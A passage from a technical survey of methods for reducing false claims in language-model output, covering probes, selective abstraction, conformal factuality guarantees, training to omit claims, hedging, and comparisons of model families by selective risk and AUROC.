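A second model can also supply activations instead of a verdict, so probes can be used even when the first model is commercial. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses this method to mark hallucinated passages. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), the probe itself takes less than half a millisecond, and nearly all the time is spent running the second model over the text.

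### Using a probe to decide what to search for

A probe that takes little compute can reduce the number of searches by flagging which claims to check. Suppose a set of biographies contains 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The probe flags 65% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, as the linear probe did for entities on LongFact. It therefore flags 130 false claims and 80 true ones. Suppose also that, after searching, the system rejects 80% of the false claims it checks and 15% of the true ones, regardless of their probe scores.

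| Policy | Searches | True claims kept | False claims kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Withhold every flagged claim | 0 | 720 | 70 | 9% |
| Search for every claim | 1,000 | 680 | 40 | 6% |
| Search only for flagged claims | 210 | 788 | 96 | 11% |

Searching only for the flagged claims removes 104 of the 200 errors with about a fifth of the searches. Zheng and colleagues give a figure of 13 model and search calls per claim for claim checking, so this policy takes 2,730 calls instead of 13,000. It also loses only 12 true claims, compared with 80 if the system withholds every flagged claim and 120 if it searches for every claim. Its selective risk is higher than that of either alternative, however, because the 70 false claims that the probe misses are never checked.

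The assumption that search works equally well on flagged claims is optimistic, because the probe probably flags true claims about obscure subjects, which are the hardest to confirm. If the search wrongly rejected 40% of the flagged true claims, the policy would lose 32 of them instead of 12.

Confident errors are the main weakness of searching only for the claims the probe flags. Suppose 50 of the 200 false claims are confident errors and the probe flags 40% of them, which was the best result in Wang's test when a reviewer checked a fifth of the answers. The search then covers 20 of the confident errors and rejects 16. If the search covered every claim, it would reject 40 of the 50.

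An operator could also check a random sample of the unflagged claims by searching for evidence, to estimate how many errors the probe misses. In 100 such claims, about 9 would be false, and the search would reject 7 of them. But it would also reject about 14 true claims, so a person would have to check the rejections before anyone could trust the estimate.

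## What to do with a doubtful claim

A low confidence score, a probe or a web search can mark a claim as doubtful, but the system still has to decide what to show the reader. Suppose a model writes "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1898" and has low confidence in the date. The year is wrong and everything else is right. The system has four options:

| Action | What the reader sees |
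|---|---|
| Withhold the whole answer | I don't know. |
| Delete the claim | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator. |
| Make the claim vaguer | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in the 1890s. |
| Hedge | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, probably born on July 24, 1898. |

Withholding the whole answer loses the two true claims, while deleting only the doubtful claim keeps them but leaves out when Earhart was born. The vaguer version is true and still gives a rough date. The hedged version loses no information, but its year is wrong, and a reader may copy it and forget the "probably".

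Withholding the whole answer makes sense when its parts are useless without one another, as in a dose calculation with one doubtful step. The parts of a biography or an explanation are usually useful on their own, so most research on long-form output focuses on editing individual claims.

### How Selective Abstraction works

In the method that Goren and colleagues call atom-wise Selective Abstraction ("atom" is their word for a claim), a model edits its own answer in six steps:

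1. The model answers the prompt as usual.
2. In a new session, it splits the answer into claims, each with one subject and one piece of information about it. The five models in the test averaged 50 claims per biography.
3. It states its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a ladder of vaguer versions, each implied by the one before. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". It also states its confidence in each version.
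5. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold. If there is none, it drops the claim.
6. The model writes a fluent text from the selected statements, adding nothing.

The method relies on the fact that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true. A model might be 55% confident that Earhart was born on July 24, 1898, 60% confident that she was born in 1898, and 96% confident that she was born in the 1890s. With a threshold of 90%, the system would write "the 1890s".

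A model doesn't automatically state higher confidence in more general versions of a claim, so the prompt includes the original claim's score and tells the model to score more general versions higher. The rise in scores is therefore partly a result of the instruction, but the scores are still informative. When the researchers pooled gpt-oss-120b's original claims with all the more general versions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, the same as for the original claims alone.

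Splitting, rewriting and reassembling an answer could each introduce new errors. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps on the ladders by hand and found that 96% were less specific than the step before and followed from it. Language models acting as judges compared about 24,400 selected statements with the reassembled texts and rated 96% as fully preserved and 0.2% as changed or contradicted.

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents by controlling how specific each claim in a response may be.

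### Vaguer claims compared with deleted ones

Goren and colleagues tested the method on long answers, using biographies of the 183 people in FActScore and responses to 76 LongFact prompts. They measured coverage by how much information the answers kept. Their fact-checking agent had 92% precision and 91% recall, which implies that it accepted about 9% of unsupported claims.

The table gives AURCs averaged over the five models. "Self-revision" means that the model freely rewrites each doubtful claim, without a ladder.

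| Prompts | Deletion | Selective Abstraction | Average reduction | Self-revision | Selective Abstraction | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.472 | 0.385 | 21% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 7% |
| LongFact | 0.258 | 0.221 | 13% | 0.060 | 0.055 | 8% |

The two Selective Abstraction columns differ because the two comparisons use different coverage ranges. Each reduction is the average of the five models' percentage reductions, so it doesn't exactly match the ratio of the average AURCs.

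Selective Abstraction beat deletion in all ten combinations of model and prompt set. It beat self-revision in nine, and the tenth showed no clear difference. Because its lead over self-revision is small, much of the benefit probably comes from simply rewriting doubtful claims, and less from the ladder.

Simpler methods did worse at matched coverage. When the researchers told the models to answer at a level of detail that fitted their uncertainty, the error rate was 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 higher on LongFact. Adding a numerical threshold to that prompt produced no useful trade-off between risk and coverage, much as Moon found for short answers.

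On ten biographies, the extra steps increased gpt-oss-120b's time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds. At a threshold of 80, the error rate fell from 81% to 64%, and the edited text kept 76% of the information. Having the model reason for longer instead took 231 seconds and lowered the error rate only to 79%.

### Where vagueness fails

The film director George Cukor died in January 1983, aged 83. In one of the paper's examples, gpt-oss-20b wrote that he died on August 11, 1993, aged 94. With a threshold of 75, the edited biography still contained the false date and age because the model's confidence in them was too high. Deletion and hedging would also have failed, since a system applies them only to claims it doubts. Goren and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend combining the method with source checks and, where the stakes are high, human review.

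Raising the threshold to 98 removed the false date. It also reduced the information kept to 18%, and the text ended by saying that at the end of his life "Cukor was an older adult." The error rate had fallen from 70% to 17%, but few readers would want a biography with so little information.

To test usefulness, Goren and colleagues had three GPT-5.6 Sol judges compare 100 unlabeled pairs of original and edited answers. The majority preferred the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and called 21 ties. The only human judge rated 30 pairs and agreed with the majority on 25. But for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, the model judges preferred the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited version in 3. Often both versions were about equally accurate, and the original had more detail. Vagueness therefore seems most useful when a model makes many errors and gives them low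 confidence.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing new prompts. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, sets it using labelled examples called calibration data, and guarantees an error rate if new cases resemble those examples. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this approach to long-form output. Its theory covers any way of making an answer less specific, but its experiments only test deleting claims.

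Suppose an operator has nine labelled biographies and wants at least 80% of future biographies to contain no false claims after deletion. In each biography, the operator finds the false claim with the highest confidence score and writes that score down. Sorted, the nine scores are

0.31, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.71, 0.83, 0.96

Keeping only claims that score above 0.55, for example, would remove every error from the first four biographies. For $n$ biographies and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the rule is to use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, where

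$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is 0.83.

If a tenth biography comes from the same source as the other nine, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, its score is at most 0.83, so the policy deletes every error. The chance of an error-free result is therefore 80%.

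This argument works for any confidence score, even a useless one, but poor scores and confident errors force the policy to delete more. For a 90% target, $k$ is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.96, so one confident error in one biography determines how much the policy deletes from all the others. For a 95% target, $k$ would be 10, which is more than the number of biographies, so the only safe output is an empty one. A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled biographies.

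Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sets. Their best practical method of scoring a claim counted how many of five new samples contained it. Deleting about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies raised the share without errors from about 25% to about 80%. In GPT-4's long answers to questions from Natural Questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting a tenth of the steps had a similar effect. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the account of his career.

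### What an average guarantee leaves open

The 80% is an average over prompts, so it is a weak guide to any one answer. Suppose half of the prompts concern famous people and half obscure ones. If 95% of the edited biographies are free of errors for famous people and 65% for obscure people, the guarantee holds, but a reader who asks about an obscure person has only a 65% chance of getting an error-free biography. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues addresses this by calibrating for subgroups of prompts. The operator has to define the groups and have enough labelled examples of each.

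Empty answers count as successes, so the policy meets the 80% target if it deletes everything from 30% of biographies and leaves an error in 20%. But among the biographies that a reader sees, 20 out of 70, or 29%, contain an error.

The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration data. An operator has only one calibration set, so the true success rate for its threshold may be higher or lower than 80%. With nine biographies, that rate has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and about a one-in-five chance of being below 70%. With 99 biographies, the standard deviation is 4 points. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts in half, the success rate varied by about 9 points, partly because the test halves were small too.

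"Free of errors" means free of claims that the checker rejects. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, counts a claim as correct if a score, such as an NLI model's estimate of support, exceeds a fixed cut-off. A guarantee based on such labels does not rule out false claims that the checker accepts.

Finally, the proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new prompt and the calibration prompts could have come in any order. A threshold calibrated on biographies therefore has no guarantee for medical questions. Goren and colleagues tested a milder change by choosing thresholds on LongFact and applying them to biographies. The balance of risk and coverage was worse than on LongFact, although the error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of datasets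 and may not hold for others.

### Limiting the share of errors instead

Requiring every remaining claim to be right is strict when a biography has 50 claims, so an operator may prefer to limit the share of false claims. Goren and colleagues do this by pooling the claims from all the calibration prompts. For each claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct, and they use a quantile of these thresholds. Over 500 runs on each set of prompts, the average error rate was close to the target.

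Their proof treats the claims as exchangeable, and their margin of error depends on the number of claims. That margin is probably too small, because a model that confuses two people gets many claims in the same biography wrong. Suppose the target error rate is 20% and the calibration set has 55 biographies of 50 claims each. If all 2,750 claims were independent, chance would typically move the measured error rate by less than 1 percentage point. If the claims in each biography were either all right or all wrong, chance would typically move it by about 5 percentage points.

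*IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with image descriptions, avoids pooling by limiting the expected share of false claims per answer. It too counts an empty description as having no errors.

#### Confidence bounds for short answers

For questions with one short answer, a system can limit the error rate among the answers it releases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance. At each threshold, they count the released answers and the errors among them, then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the target error rate, they choose the one that releases the most answers. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that it cannot meet the target.

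With $n$ released answers, an observed error rate $\hat{R}$ and a permitted failure chance $\gamma$, the simpler of their two bounds, due to Hoeffding, is

$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a threshold releases 200 calibration answers, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator wants 95% confidence while comparing ten thresholds. Each threshold gets a tenth of the permitted 5% failure probability, so $\gamma = 0.005$. The observed error rate is 5%, but the upper bound on the true error rate is 16.5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is 10.4%. With a target of 12%, this threshold would be acceptable only under the Clopper–Pearson bound. The proof requires dividing the failure probability among the thresholds, but the paper's pseudocode omits that step.

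Unlike Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee, this one holds with a stated probability for the particular calibration set the operator has, and counts only released answers. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bound, also with one answer per question. Neither method has been shown to work on a biography, which contains many related claims.

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) offers a weaker guarantee. It samples several short answers, filters out the least certain and returns a set that should contain at least one acceptable answer. On TriviaQA, with a permitted failure rate of 9.75%, the sets contained no acceptable answer 8–9% of the time. A set can meet this guarantee and still contain several wrong answers, so *SAFER* does not identify which claims in a biography an operator should keep.

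#### Claims that depend on each other

Deleting claims one by one can also break an argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that judging claims independently suits biographies but fails for reasoning, where a step needs support from earlier steps. An earlier method keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on, but it needs a correct map of those dependencies. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead favours high-confidence text during generation. It reports that this produces more useful output than filtering afterwards, especially when claims depend strongly on each other.

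Some of these tests are small. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) filters claims in answers that draw on several documents, with targets of 90% and 95%, but tests this on only 60 questions. If half of them served as calibration data, the 95% threshold would depend only on the worst answer.

### Training a model to leave claims out

A developer can instead train a model to write only what it is likely to get right. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train a model on edited versions of its own drafts. The base model first answers each training prompt several times. A larger model, Llama3-405B, then compares the parts of a draft with a reference text and marks the wrong ones. For biographies, the researchers delete the wrong claims. For mathematics, medicine and code, where later parts depend on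 earlier ones, they replace everything from the first mistake onwards with "Unsure from here".

The choice of draft controls how cautious the model becomes. A poor draft is short after editing, so training on the edited version teaches the model to say less. The trained model needs no extra computation when it answers, but each level of caution requires a separate training run.

One Llama3-70B model, trained with HALT on all four subjects and tuned for accuracy, got 87% of its statements right, compared with 51% after ordinary training. It gave 25% of the correct statements needed for full answers, 53% as many as the ordinary model gave. These averages imply that, for every 100 statements needed, the ordinary model gave about 47 right and 45 wrong, while the HALT model gave 25 right and 4 wrong. HALT thus removed over 90% of the errors and nearly half of the correct statements.

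*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* compares the method with other kinds of training and with cutting answers at random, but not with deleting claims below a confidence threshold. It therefore doesn't show whether training is a better way to select which claims to omit than a threshold would have been.

### Training compared with thresholding

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026, on short factual questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At matched coverage, a trained model can have fewer errors either because it answers better or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold. They separate the two with the formula

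$$R = \frac{r_0}{\phi} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $R$ is selective risk, $\phi$ is coverage and $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

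Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a policy withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 23%. If training also corrects a net 4 of the 70, 12 errors remain and the risk falls to 17%, although the policy is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

The researchers first examined TruthRL, which trains a model by rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. Of the questions the trained model declined to answer, the original model would have got 84% wrong on average. Using a threshold on the original model's token probabilities to decide when to abstain brought that figure to only 59%, but using a threshold on semantic entropy brought it to 85%. TruthRL's remaining advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers.

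This suggested training a model only to answer correctly and using a threshold to decide when it abstains. The table compares the average selective risk of three models trained to abstain with that of two thresholding policies at the same coverage. Both policies use a probe's output as the confidence score.

| Abstention training | Its risk | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
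|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29% | 25% | 21% |
| TruthRL | 27% | 31% | 26% |
| UCPO | 32% | 26% | 23% |

Accuracy training plus a threshold did best on average, but its lead over TruthRL is small and comes from one model. Across three versions of TruthRL, it lowered risk by 5 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and was slightly worse on the other two models. Its clearer advantage is that the threshold can be adjusted, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining usually shifted coverage by less than 5 points.

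Accuracy training often made token probabilities and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B. This is consistent with the rise in confident errors that Huang and colleagues found after similar training. Their cap on the margin only partly prevented that rise. Probes were less affected because the researchers refitted them to the trained model.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also found selection more reliable than training, on short answers by Qwen3-14B. They taught a separate copy of the model to judge 8,000 labelled answers. Compared with a calibrated P(True) score, this selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate from 23% to 15%. Training the answering model itself gave no consistent gain, though the training runs were small. When the selector was used on another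 question set, NQ-Open, without recalibration, it scored worse than never answering.

Both comparisons favour a separate, adjustable threshold for short answers. A similar test for long answers would have to compare HALT with claim deletion on the same model at the same coverage.

### Hedging

A model can hedge a doubtful claim, keeping it but warning the reader about it. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this with a version of HALT that marks doubtful parts as "Uncertain" instead of leaving them out. On mathematics, medicine and code, the answers were about as complete as those of an ordinary model, and the unmarked parts were about as accurate as HALT's shortened answers. They did not test it on biographies, where a model could keep adding uncertain statements indefinitely.

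The benefit of hedging depends on what readers do with the marks, which the experiment did not measure. Hedging is no safer than releasing the full answer if readers ignore every mark, and it has the same effect as deletion if they skip every marked part. It is better than both only if readers check the marked parts. A programmer might do this by testing a doubtful line of code, but a reader of a biography has no such quick test. Hedges might also make confident errors more convincing, because a false claim without a mark appears to have passed a check.

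## How model families of similar size differ

The choice of model can affect AURC more than how its doubtful claims are handled. Goren and colleagues reduced AURC from 0.710 to 0.590 for gpt-oss-20b's biographies by replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones instead of deleting them. Qwen3-30B, a model of broadly similar size, scored 0.470 with deletion.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The "30B" in Qwen3-30B, for example, means 30 billion parameters. A family is a series of models from one developer, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Two models of the same size can differ in training data, later training, prompt format and vocabulary, so a difference in their results doesn't by itself show that one is better at detecting its own errors.

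### Long answers

Goren and colleagues gave five models the same prompts. The table shows each model's AURC when the system deletes doubtful claims, and the average number of claims in its unedited answers.

| Model | Claims per biography | AURC, biographies | Claims per LongFact answer | AURC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 0.116 | 52 | 0.140 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70 | 0.604 | 72 | 0.364 |
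| gpt-oss-20b | 61 | 0.710 | 63 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-30B | 42 | 0.470 | 68 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 0.459 | 53 | 0.303 |

gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B are the closest match in size between families. Both use only 3 to 4 billion of their parameters for each token, so they need similar amounts of computation. Qwen3-30B had the lower AURC on both sets of prompts, and it kept its lead when the system rewrote doubtful claims instead of deleting them.

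Model size was a poor predictor of performance. Qwen3-4B did about as well as Qwen3-30B on biographies and better than gpt-oss-120b, which is 30 times as large. On LongFact, however, its AURC was nearly twice that of Qwen3-30B.

AURCs are not strictly comparable between models, because each model's AURC is computed over a different range of coverage. On LongFact, the range changes which gpt-oss model looks better. With vaguer claims, gpt-oss-20b does slightly better than the other gpt-oss model over the range shared with deletion (0.279 against 0.290) but worse over the range shared with self-revision (0.080 against 0.056). Qwen3-30B beats gpt-oss-20b over both ranges.

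Families also respond differently to the same method. Goren and colleagues tested a method that samples five answers and merges what they have in common. At the same coverage, its error rate was 37 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's on Qwen3-30B's biographies, but only 2 points higher on gpt-oss-20b's.

Making claims vaguer instead of deleting them also helped some models more than others. On biographies, it reduced AURC by 36% for GPT-5.2 and 26% for gpt-oss-120b, but only 10% for Qwen3-4B. The first two models wrote between five and six vaguer versions of each claim on average, while Qwen3-4B wrote about three. Some of the benefit may therefore depend on how well a model writes alternatives rather than how well it judges its own claims.

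### Accuracy and ranking

A difference in accuracy can hide a difference in ranking when AURC is the only measure. Suppose a share $e$ of a model's claims is false. With many equally weighted claims and the full range of coverage,

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} = e, \qquad \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

If 80% of a model's claims are false, its AURC is at least 0.48 even when its confidence scores rank the claims perfectly. That is worse than the 0.45 that a model with 45% false claims would get from a random ranking.

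On ten biographies, 92% of gpt-oss-20b's claims and 81% of gpt-oss-120b's lacked support when the models reasoned only briefly. The gpt-oss models' high AURCs on biographies may therefore come mostly from false claims rather than poor ranking. Goren and colleagues report AUROC only for gpt-oss-120b, so it is unclear from their results whether Qwen3-30B ranks its claims better than gpt-oss-20b or just makes fewer errors.

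On the maze puzzles in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, the more accurate models tended to be worse at ranking their own steps, although this test covered only some of the models. Since reasoning also tends to raise precision and lower AUROC, comparing a reasoning model from one family with an ordinary instruction-tuned model from another would partly measure the effect of reasoning.

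All five models in the biography test are reasoning models, but the amount of reasoning still matters. At high reasoning effort, the share of unsupported claims fell from 92% to 80% for gpt-oss-20b and from 81% to 79% for gpt-oss-120b. This reduced the gap between the two models from 11 percentage points to 1.

Comparing two models' error rates at the same confidence threshold can still be unfair, because one model may lose more information than the other. At a threshold of 80, making claims vaguer lowered the error rate of both gpt-oss models to 64%, but gpt-oss-120b kept 76% of its original information, while gpt-oss-20b kept only 36%.

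### Length, labels and chance

Qwen3-4B wrote fewer than half as many claims per biography as gpt-oss-20b. A model that writes less can keep to the best-known facts, which lowers its error rate without improving its confidence scores. Each model also split its own answers into claims, so some of the difference may come from how finely each one divided the text. Length probably doesn't explain the LongFact result, since Qwen3-30B wrote slightly more claims than gpt-oss-20b and its AURC was still half as high.

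The judge, gpt-oss-120b, is another possible source of bias because two of the tested models belong to its family. If it makes the same factual errors as they do, it would label some of their false claims as true, which would lower their AURCs. These two models still had the highest AURCs on biographies, so this bias could only have made the gap look smaller.

A different bias could have widened the gap. The judge rejected any claim it found no support for in Wikipedia, and models that write more may include more obscure details. Goren and colleagues had people check 100 statements from each model but report only the overall agreement, so it is unclear whether the judge was equally accurate for all five models.

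Chance also matters more than the published intervals suggest. Goren and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual claims, as if the claims in one biography were independent. If an answer has $m$ claims and the errors within it have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average error rate grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1 and AURC behaves roughly like an average, the 95% interval for gpt-oss-20b's biographies would widen from 0.68–0.74 to about 0.63–0.79, and the interval for Qwen3-30B's from 0.44–0.50 to about 0.40–0.54. These intervals still wouldn't overlap, and neither would the widened intervals for LongFact. But the gap of 0.04 between the two gpt-oss models on LongFact could easily be due to chance.

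The intervals may also contain a mistake. For self-revision of gpt-oss-20b's biographies, the reported AURC is 0.426, which lies outside its interval of 0.440 to 0.499.

### Confident errors on short questions

Short-answer tests include models that are closer in size. The table covers the five instruction-tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested, again with a threshold of 0.95. The last two columns give the share of passing answers that are wrong, first from the paper's main count and then from a second count in its appendix. The second count leaves out Mistral-Nemo.

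| Model | Accuracy | Answers that pass | Confident errors, share of all questions | Passing answers that are wrong | Same share, second count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 25% | 6.1% | 25% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 25% | 2.7% | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 31% | 7.9% | 26% | 8% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 48% | 24% | 2.5% | 11% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 43% | 40% | 9.3% | 23% | 9% |

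Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are the easiest to compare directly, because the threshold passes 25% of the answers from each. In the main count, 25% of Mistral-7B's passing answers are wrong, compared with 11% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

Nearly all of this gap comes from how well token probability separates each model's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than from Mistral-7B's lower accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's right answers were 10 times as likely to pass as its wrong ones, while Mistral-7B's were only 4.2 times as likely. If Llama-3.1-8B kept its ratio of 10 but was only as accurate as Mistral-7B, 12% of its passing answers would be wrong.

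Qwen3-8B looks slightly worse than Mistral-7B in the main count, but more of its answers pass the threshold. Withholding the least certain fifth of those answers lowers Qwen3-8B's coverage to 25%, which matches Mistral-7B's. At that coverage, Qwen3-8B's selective risk is 21% and Mistral-7B's is 25%, even though Qwen3-8B is less accurate over all the questions.

#### Two counts of the same questions

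The second count also puts Qwen3-8B ahead of Mistral-7B, and by a wider margin. In this count, about half of the answers from the three smaller models pass the threshold, roughly twice as many as in the main count. Instruction tuning lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42% in one count but raised it from 36% to 48% in the other. The prompts or the rules for marking answers probably differed.

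Of the models included in both counts, Llama-3.1-8B has the smallest share of wrong answers in each. This result is more reliable than any ranking of Mistral-7B against Qwen3-8B.

The effect of size is less clear. Qwen3-14B does slightly better than Qwen3-8B in the main count and slightly worse in the second. Mistral-Nemo-12B does much better than Mistral-7B, but the two models also differ in vocabulary and training.

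The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of family. In the second count, 21% of Mistral-7B's passing answers on PopQA's more obscure subjects were wrong, compared with 9% on TriviaQA. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 9% and 3%. A researcher who tested Mistral-7B on TriviaQA and Llama-3.1-8B on those PopQA subjects would therefore find the same 9% error rate for both.

A model's error rate can differ even between question sets drawn from the same sources. On a pilot set of 2,000 questions, mostly about well-known subjects, 13% of the tuned Mistral-7B's answers were confident errors. On the full set of about 22,000, the figure was 7%. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the shorter answers in the pilot set.

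### Declining unanswerable questions

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether ten models from five families decline unanswerable questions. This is a different skill from avoiding confident errors, so the results are weak evidence about those errors in the previous table.

In the table below, the margin is how far the best answering token leads the best abstaining token. AUROC measures how often an answerable question has a higher margin than an unanswerable one, and accuracy is the share of questions for which the sign of the margin gives the right decision. The last column gives results for a small classifier that uses the network components involved in the decision instead of the margin. All figures are averages over three question sets.

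| Model | AUROC, margin | Accuracy, margin | AUROC, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.689 | 62.3% | 0.807 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.790 | 71.4% | 0.874 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.722 | 64.4% | 0.807 |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 0.780 | 70.5% | 0.837 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.725 | 65.5% | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.784 | 65.1% | 0.874 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.798 | 69.7% | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.854 | 77.0% | 0.889 |
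| Ministral 3 14B | 0.848 | 75.3% | 0.877 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.830 | 71.1% | 0.888 |

Models of similar size differ by up to 0.10 in AUROC, and their ranking depends on which score is used. Among the five smallest, Qwen 3.5 4B ranks third when scored by its margin but first when scored by the classifier. Its internal activations evidently contain useful information that its output does not fully reflect.

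In this table, the larger model in each family always does better. The reverse was true on two other question sets, HotpotQA and SelfAware, where the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, the 8-billion Llama and the 14-billion Phi made less accurate decisions from the margin than the smaller models in the same families. On SelfAware, accuracy was 64% for the 4-billion Qwen and 54% for the 9-billion Qwen.

A low rate of unwarranted answers can also be misleading. Qwen 3.5 9B's margin favoured answering on only 11% of the unanswerable questions, the lowest rate of the ten models, while Gemma 3 4B had the highest, 41%. But if there were equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, Qwen's overall accuracy of about 70% implies that it also leaned towards declining about half of the answerable ones, compared with about 30% for Gemma. Qwen was more cautious but only modestly better at distinguishing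 the two kinds of question.

### Training, templates and tokens

Later training is a plausible cause of the differences in confident errors between families. In the main count by Huang and colleagues, 3–4% of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong for each of the five base models. After instruction tuning, the shares ranged from 11% to 26%. However, far fewer of the base models' answers passed the threshold, and including more of them might have revealed larger differences between the base models.

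A better test compares different training recipes on one base model. Tulu 3 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer tuned independently of Meta. After its final training stage, 13% of its passing answers were wrong, compared with 11% for Meta's version. The paper's counts of confident errors for the shared base model range from 23 to 63, so a gap this small is weak evidence that the recipes differ.

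Huang and colleagues asked the two versions to review their answers and confirm them, correct them or reply "I do not know". Meta's version gave up 13% of its confident errors and kept 94% of its confident right answers. The preference-trained version of Tulu 3 gave up nearly all of its errors but kept only 2% of its right answers. These models have the same size, design and pretraining, so a method that works on one may not work on the other.

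The prompt template also changes the size of the gap between families. Mistral-7B made 2.6 times as many confident errors as Llama-3-8B when both used their chat templates, and 8 times as many when both were given the bare question. The templates differ in content as well as format. Qwen's begins with a statement that the model is a helpful assistant, while Mistral's and Llama's contain only the instruction and the question.

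Tokenization can affect the count even when two models are equally sure of an answer. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama-3.1-8B and 152,000 for Qwen3. A model with a smaller vocabulary splits more names into multiple tokens.

Suppose two models each give the same wrong name a total probability of 0.80. If one model writes the name as a single token, the geometric mean is 0.80 and the threshold withholds it. If the other needs five tokens, the geometric mean is

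$$0.80^{1/5} \approx 0.956$$

and the name passes. This effect may add to Mistral-7B's confident errors, but it can't explain why Qwen3 makes so many with the largest vocabulary of the three. A researcher can avoid the problem by using the product of the token probabilities, which is 0.80 in both cases.

### A fairer comparison

A fair test would give every model the same prompts about both well-known and obscure subjects. It would keep the amount of reasoning the same and run each model with and without its template. One outside program would split all the answers, so no model could change its error rate by dividing its own text more finely.

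The report should then give three results for each model: the error rate before abstention, the AUROC of the confidence score, and the selective risk at several matched levels of coverage. The first two distinguish a model that makes fewer errors from one whose confidence score is better at identifying them. For long answers, the report should give the AUROC within each answer as well as the AUROC pooled across answers.

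Coverage is a share of what each model first wrote, so matching it is not quite enough to compare models on long answers. At 50% coverage, an average biography would keep about 30 claims if gpt-oss-20b wrote it and about 14 if Qwen3-4B did. A researcher should also compare the models when they release the same number of claims or the same amount of information.

The judge should come from outside the tested families, and people should check enough of its labels for each model. If the judge's labels match human labels in 90 of 100 cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 500 labels per model, it falls below 3 points.

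Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts. For a set of 183 biographies, a researcher would draw 183 names at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between two models on those names. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference depends on the choice of people.

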